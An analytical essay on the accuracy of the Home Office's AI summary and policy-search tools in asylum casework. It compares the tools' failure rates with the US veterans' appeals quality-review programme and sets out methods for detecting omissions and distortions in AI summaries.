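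The department might defend the rule by saying that every summary leaves things out and that this one is meant only to orient officials. That defence is much less reasonable if officials don't then read the whole transcript carefully.

No other routine check fills the gap. The department's monthly quality checks do not cover the summaries, as Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026. Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. They may have been mostly content, or too busy to write. But officials can't report omissions they haven't noticed, so the inbox would mainly receive reports of false statements even if omissions were more common.

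### Did the tool get worse?

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners calling both the 22 and 15 percent figures "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9 percent. Both are higher, but the percentages don't measure the same thing.

| | 2024 pilot | After the April 2026 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them | 203 |
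| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Could an omission alone fail a summary? | Yes | No |
| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at first review |
| What followed | Specialists removed the summary before any official used it | A second review |

The later rule is more lenient about omissions, which by itself should have lowered the failure rate. But it is stricter in another way, because specialists can now fail an accurate and complete summary if they find it unhelpful. The markers and the mix of interviews may also have been different. The failure rate could have risen because the tool does worse in ordinary use than it did in the pilot, or because the markers became more demanding. Marking a batch of the pilot's summaries under the later rule would help to show which explanation is right.

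During the pilot, summaries that the specialists rejected never reached officials. If the later sample is representative, officials now use many summaries that a specialist would reject, at least on first reading.

### Reading everything in less time

In March 2026, the minister Norris cited a saving of 23 minutes per transcript and added that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". These two claims are hard to reconcile. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tools save time only to the extent that people read the summary instead.

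This is unproven, like the similar doubt in the legal opinion, because officials may read faster without skipping anything. But some users told the Home Office in interviews that they had saved little time because the summary gave no references to the transcript. Presumably these officials had tried to trace its statements back to the transcript and had to hunt for them. If so, those who checked saved the least time, and the average saving of 23 minutes came mainly from those who didn't. The designers had left out the references to keep the pilot technically simple.

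Pressure to decide more cases makes officials less likely to read everything. In the inspectors' survey, 84 percent of decision-makers said that senior managers put quantity first, and 2 percent said quality. The department also raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main asylum offices was meeting its quality target. Officials can more easily follow a rule to read everything when they have 72 minutes per transcript than when they have 49.

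It isn't clear that the 23-minute saving from the pilot has carried over into ordinary work either. The Open Rights Group found that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29 percent. These figures don't show that the tool slowed anyone down, since staffing and the mix of cases may have changed too.

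### The policy search tool

The Home Office tested its policy search tool between October and December 2024. The 50 officials using it logged 270 cases, and the 30 working without it logged 214. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. A sample of decisions again showed similar quality in both groups. Officials still had to open the full policy note, which was a sensible safeguard.

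Users said the tool gave them enough information and references for 82 percent of their queries. But they are poorly placed to judge this, because an official who has to ask about conditions in a country may not realise that the answer leaves out a recent change. By the time of the inspection, the tool was in use across the asylum offices, and Tuckett reports that its effectiveness and reliability "were varied".

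Norris told Parliament that the department logs every question put to the tool and that the logs can be audited, so it has records with which to investigate. He also said that specialists were continuing to test the tool. But in August 2026 Turley confirmed that this testing had stopped, and the Electronic Immigration Network says the tool has no ongoing quality control comparable even to the checks on a small sample of interview summaries.

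Norris also mentioned a third tool in development, which would help caseworkers write asylum letters. If the department introduces it, software could produce both the summary an official reads and a draft of the reasons an assessor later scores.

### Fifteen years of quality review in the United States

The Home Office's experience with its tools is short, and most of the evidence about them comes from the department itself or from a group campaigning against them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans whose benefit claims have failed, has a much longer record. That record covers decisions people made without AI, but it shows how a quality check can go on for years without improving what it measures.

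Ho and Marcus (2019) note in *When the VA Misrepresents Performance, Veterans Suffer* that the Board of Veterans' Appeals decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, a 62 percent increase. The board reported that 94 percent of its 2018 decisions were accurate, but the federal court that hears appeals from the board has for years sent back most of the decisions that reach it.

Both facts can be true. Suppose the board issues 1,000 decisions, veterans appeal 50, and the court sends back 35. The court has found fault with 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed but only 3.5 percent of all the board's decisions, and veterans presumably appeal the weakest decisions most often. The court's figures alone therefore don't prove that the board's accuracy rate was wrong.

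For nearly 15 years, the board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions for quality review, which made a fairer test possible. Full-time staff lawyers read these drafts, and when they found a legal error they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the opinion. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed opinions should have been alike apart from the review. If the review was catching the errors that mattered in court, the reviewed opinions should have fared better there.

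In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) analyzed data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back. One of the four researchers, David Ames, had led the office that ran the reviews.

The researchers concluded from internal records that the programme probably failed because of its design. The board used the same reviews to correct errors and to calculate its accuracy rate, so each extra error reviewers recorded lowered that rate. Ho and Marcus write that the programme gave the board no incentive to improve and gave Congress no meaningful measure of its performance. A lenient definition of error kept the accuracy rate high and left the remaining errors for the court to find.

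The board has continued to check a random sample of drafts each month for types of error that it defines itself, and it also monitors what happens to its decisions in court. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later found that the board had not fully assessed the underlying causes of its common errors. If a reviewer records only that an opinion overlooked some evidence, the record doesn't show why. The cause might be the judge's workload or the way someone prepared the file.

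The Home Office has been more candid than the board was, since it scores just over half of its decisions as satisfactory. But it has proposed to ministers publicly describing decisions scored 3 or 4 as "correct decisions with errors". Counting these with the satisfactory decisions would bring the share of correct decisions in the inspectors' data to 94 percent, the same figure the board reported for 2018. Tuckett warns that the new label could increase the proportion of lower-quality decisions that count as correct.

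Appeals in the UK don't provide much of a corrective either. Since moving to a new case system, the Home Office has been unable to tell its asylum offices the appeal results of their decisions, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. One unit reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach a tribunal. Of the refusals it withdrew in 2024, 74 percent were incorrect or partly flawed, and the officials who made them were not reliably told.

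## Which checks do find distorted inputs?

The specialists who marked 203 of the Home Office's interview summaries were examining the documents in which a distortion could appear. The most direct way to find one is to compare the summary with the transcript, and the result can depend on which of the two the reviewer starts from.

### Starting from the transcript

A specialist who starts from the summary will look up each of its statements. In the invented asylum case, the specialist would probably find the beating on page 31 but, as with links, could miss the calendar explanation.

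Before opening the summary, a specialist can list the facts in the transcript that bear on the claim. The list would include the two dates, the calendar, the two nights and the beating. Looking for each fact in the summary would reveal both omissions and the change from "two nights" to "briefly". It wouldn't reveal an invented detail, because that detail wouldn't be on the list, so a full comparison also requires checking each detail in the summary against the transcript.

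Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers work much better when the facts are listed first. They argue that a model asked whether anything is missing has no text to examine. Rewording the question, asking it eight times and having software rewrite the prompt all failed to make the checkers usable. The method that caught 36.9 percent of incomplete clinical notes lists the transcript's facts and checks them in a single request to a model. Another method, which checks each fact separately, caught 24.6 percent and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of complete notes. It can cost about ten times as much, but each flag names the missing fact, so a person can look it up. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared under another heading, perhaps the least harmful kind of omission.

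People are not reliable checkers either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

Comparisons with the source are also more informative when reviewers rate how harmful each error could be. For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), reviewers checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 hospital visits. Of these summaries, 47 percent omitted relevant information and 42 percent contained invented information. But the average error scored 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three errors scored 4 or more. GPT-4 is an old model, but a raw count of a newer model's errors could mislead in the same way.

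### Software that looks for gaps

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built a checker from the records of 5,000 hospital admissions. They used doctors' summaries of these stays to train a small model to predict which sentences from the notes a doctor would include. For each new AI summary, this model picks the 100 sentences from the patient's notes that are most likely to matter. A language model then looks for each one in the summary, and the checker flags those that are missing. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

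Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor confirmed 56.4 percent of the flags as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4 percent. The figures were 33.2 and 6.8 percent for a more expensive system in which a language model judged the importance of every sentence. The doctors evidently disagreed often about what a summary needed to include. The study also included no deliberately worthless flags, so it can't show how readily the doctors would have confirmed one.

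It also does not show how many omissions the software missed. To find out, the doctors would have had to read whole records, each about 580 sentences long.

An asylum version would need examples of what a good summary includes. Lists that experienced asylum lawyers had made from transcripts would be slower to produce than a set of past decision letters, the obvious source, but probably safer. The inspectors found that officials had often failed to explore or weigh important facts. If the letters seldom mention injuries, for example, software trained on them would learn to treat injuries as unimportant.

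### How many summaries to check

A department that can't compare every summary can compare a random sample. If a share p of the summaries is faulty and the reviewer never misses a fault, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty summary. If 1 percent of summaries are faulty, it takes 299 checks. These numbers assume that checking a faulty summary always reveals the fault, but real reviewers miss some. The clinicians who tested the *CARE* tool found only about half of the omissions without its help.

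| Share of summaries that are faulty | Reviewer finds every fault | Reviewer finds half | Software finds 36.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 811 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 161 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 80 |

Software also raises false alarms. At the 6.2 percent rate that Fox and colleagues measured for the single-request method, 811 checks would produce about 50 false alarms and three correct ones, and someone would have to sort through them all.

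Finding one faulty summary proves that faults exist, but it doesn't show much about where they are concentrated. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that it is unknown how the pilot's errors were distributed by nationality, language and complexity. A department that suspected the tool of failing on interviews in one language would need 299 checks from that language alone.

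The department also needs to define what counts as a fault before it starts. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 clinical notes written by three commercial AI products. They had AI reviewers assess a sample of 1,295 possible errors twice, using the same model and evidence, and the reviewers confirmed 9.3 percent under a strict instruction and then 79.0 percent under a lenient one. A department could therefore lower its published failure rate just by rewording its marking guide.

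An outside auditor would have less reason to do this. The Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit of its tools.

### Links to the transcript

*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes an interface called Traceable Texts, which connects phrases in an AI summary to the corresponding phrases in the source. In a study for *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight participants checked AI answers about documents, with and without supporting passages. When they had no passages, or the passages weren't enough, they often used keyword search instead. An asylum official could search a transcript for "beat", but only if he already suspected an injury, and he would find nothing if the interpreter had said "they hurt me".

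Links to sources help readers catch invented details and dropped qualifications most of all, because readers can compare each statement with the original. But readers still have to decide which links to open. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that the citations in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM don't indicate which statements are most likely to be wrong.

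Ordinary links seldom reveal omissions, but a designer could instead shade every part of the transcript that no statement draws on. The calendar explanation would then be shaded, but so would most of the other 50 pages. The official would still need software to rank the shaded passages, as Lin and colleagues' checker does.

### Showing the summary to the applicant

The woman in the invented case wouldn't need a list of facts to notice that the beating was missing. She could also find mistakes that comparing the summary with the transcript can't reveal. If an interpreter in an asylum interview turned "two nights" into "two hours", the transcript and the summary could agree and both be wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested whether AI tools would carry interpreter errors into their notes, using scripted Spanish and English medical consultations with 20 deliberate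 errors.

Like an appeal, though, this check would rarely catch an omission that helped her. She might not know which details matter legally, and she might need a translator or lawyer to notice a change of tone. The case for asking her rests on what she knows, since nobody appears to have tested how well asylum applicants check AI summaries.

Disclosure could delay each case by two weeks if applicants had ten working days to respond. Officials could work on other cases in the meantime, but they would have to read the responses, some of which would dispute harmless omissions. The department could avoid much of the delay by sending the summary with the interview record, which applicants are already allowed to correct, as Illingworth notes.

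### Keeping the summary, the prompt and the model version

Keeping records lets someone look for a distortion later, though it doesn't detect one. If the department kept the summary in the woman's file, a tribunal could see where the official got the word "briefly". A saved prompt could also help show whether anyone had steered the tool.

The Open Rights Group warns in its policy paper that Microsoft's Azure service regularly replaces model versions, so the tool could change without the Home Office's knowledge. It adds that nothing guarantees staff can't alter the prompt from case to case. Similarly, none of the three products gave the auditors of the 565 clinical notes a version number, so the auditors could record only that they had collected the notes in June and August 2026. If someone repeats the audit and gets a different failure rate, it will be hard to tell whether the products have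 changed.

The department needs to keep the summary itself as well as the means of producing it, because a model can write something different on a second run and a supplier can withdraw the model. Storage would cost very little, since 200,000 one-page summaries at 5 kilobytes each would take up one gigabyte. The department would have to store each version of the prompt only once, with the date and the name of whoever changed it.

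### Running the tool again

With these records, a reviewer can summarise the same interview many times and see which facts appear in only some of the summaries. Journalists did something similar for CJR's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism*, running each query five times because the tools often gave slightly different answers.

In October 2026, Illingworth tried to test the Home Office's tool from outside the department. He rebuilt the prompt that the department had refused to publish, sat the interview himself, and ran the prompt a hundred times to show how the summary changed. Because he had given the answers, he was well placed to notice omissions. But his prompt may differ from the real one, so his test can illustrate how such a tool behaves but can't establish what any official read. The Home Office could repeat the test with the real prompt and transcripts it already holds.

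Running the tool a hundred times gives a fairly good estimate of how often it omits a fact. If the beating appeared in 70 of the summaries, the tool would probably include it between 61 and 79 percent of the time, and the official would have received, by chance, a summary that left it out. If it appeared in none, the reviewer could change the prompt and run the tool again to see whether the prompt's wording caused the omission.

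But a few runs can all miss the same fact. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno had two consumer AI systems summarise short animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. If a tool includes a fact in one of every 20 runs on average, there is only a 23 percent chance that it will appear at least once in five runs, and a 95 percent chance requires 59 runs. If the tool never includes the fact, more runs with the same prompt won't help.

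A reviewer can also delete the beating from the transcript and見 see whether the summaries change. If they don't, they probably weren't conveying it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes an automated version, which alters a fact in the source and measures how much this changes the probability that a language model assigns to the existing summary. In tests on meeting summaries, the best version scored 0.825 at telling omitted facts from covered ones, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only read the texts and 0.5 for guessing. The test had only 80 matched pairs, and someone using the method on a case file would still need candidate facts to alter.

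As in the hiring experiments, a reviewer could also run the same application many times, changing only the applicant's nationality, and see whether the flag or the tone changes.

### Deciding the case again

In the invented case, a second official could decide the claim from the full file without seeing the summary or the first decision. If the second official granted the claim and mentioned the beating, a reviewer would know to compare the summary with the file's account of the beating. This check can also expose the effects of the summary's tone and order, because the second official has not read it.

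But officials sometimes disagree even when they read the same material. Suppose two officials who both use the full file disagree in 20 percent of cases, and this rises to 25 percent when one of them uses a summary. Four in five of the disagreements would then have happened without the summary. A department would need about 1,090 pairs of decisions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Each pair also requires an extra decision, so this check makes most sense for a small sample in which someone investigates every disagreement.

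### Withholding the summary at random

A department can measure the average effect of summaries by choosing at random which cases get one. If the grant rates for cases with and without summaries differ by more than chance would explain, the summaries caused the difference. The comparison captures every way summaries can change the average outcome, including by leading officials to read less of the file.

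Small effects require large trials. The approximate number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two grant rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 50 to 45 percent, n is about 1,560. For a fall from 50 to 48 percent, it is about 9,800.

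On the same assumptions, the Home Office pilot's groups of 334 and 95 cases were large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more. If the share of successful claims fell from 50 to 45 percent, one in ten applicants who would otherwise have succeeded would lose their claims, and the pilot would have had about a 14 percent chance of detecting the fall. Even that is an overestimate, because the assessors scored only a sample of the decisions.

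The formula applies when the department randomises case by case. If the department instead gave summaries to some officials and not to others, a few unusually strict officials could make one group look worse. If each official decided 30 cases and the correlation between decisions by the same official was 0.05, the number of cases needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, to about 3,800 per group.

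Opposite errors can also cancel out. Summaries that leave out injuries might cause some applicants to lose their claims while summaries that leave out damaging admissions help others, and the grant rate would stay the same. The trial should therefore also record how often the decision letters deal with the important facts in the transcript.

Withholding a summary seems fair to applicants, because officials without one would work as they all did before the rollout.

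### Measuring the effect of a flag

A flag leaves the file unchanged, so a reviewer has to look at the results of many cases. In the invented visa example, 67 percent of flagged applications and 23 percent of the others were refused, but these rates couldn't show whether the flag caused the difference.

The department could find out by sending a random selection of flagged applications for an ordinary reading, without showing officials the flag. The difference in the example is so large that the formula gives only about 16 applications per group, but the formula is rough for such small numbers and 30 would be safer. If the refusal rate fell to 23 percent, the routing and the flag must have caused the difference. An ordinary reading could miss a dangerous application, so the department might exclude applications with the most serious flags from the test.

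Where random selection isn't acceptable, analysts can compare cases just above and below the tool's threshold. If the tool flags every score of 70 or more, applicants who score 69 and 71 should be similar, so a sudden jump in refusals at 70 suggests that the flag influences decisions. This method needs many cases near the threshold and measures the flag's effect only there. Like the random test, it can't show which decisions were right.

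When a tool screens people out completely, as in the hiring process where nobody saw applicants below the threshold, there are no later decisions to compare. But the employer could ask someone to read a random sample of the rejected applications.

### Checking against the alternative

Comparing every summary with its transcript could take more time than the tool saves. If it takes 90 minutes to list the facts in a transcript and check the summary for them, checking 10,000 summaries would take 15,000 hours. At the 23 minutes per transcript that Norris cited, the tool would save about 3,800 hours. Checking a random sample of 299 would take about 450 hours, or 12 percent of the time saved. A full comparison would add much less time if officials really did read everything, because they could note the important facts as they read and spend a few minutes looking for them in the summary.

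Human-written summaries also contain errors. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinical notes that researchers commonly use as a standard of accuracy, and every one differed from its transcript in some way that mattered. The notes came from two collections, which averaged 10.7 and 7.1 such differences per note.

People have still done better than AI in several direct comparisons. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* describes an older trial in which reviewers who didn't know AI was involved scored human summaries at 81 percent and AI summaries at 47 percent. *One note in three* cites a recent comparison in which notes by 11 AI products scored below human notes on every measure of quality. It also cites a supplier's own study, which found invented content in 31 percent of the supplier's AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes.

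A department that replaces a clerk's digest with an AI summary should therefore mark both by the same rule. But the Home Office's tool didn't replace a digest. Officials previously worked from the transcript and often missed things. A 22 percent failure rate among summaries doesn't show whether they now miss more or less than before. Randomly withholding the summary from some officials could show this, because some of them would also have skimmed page 31.
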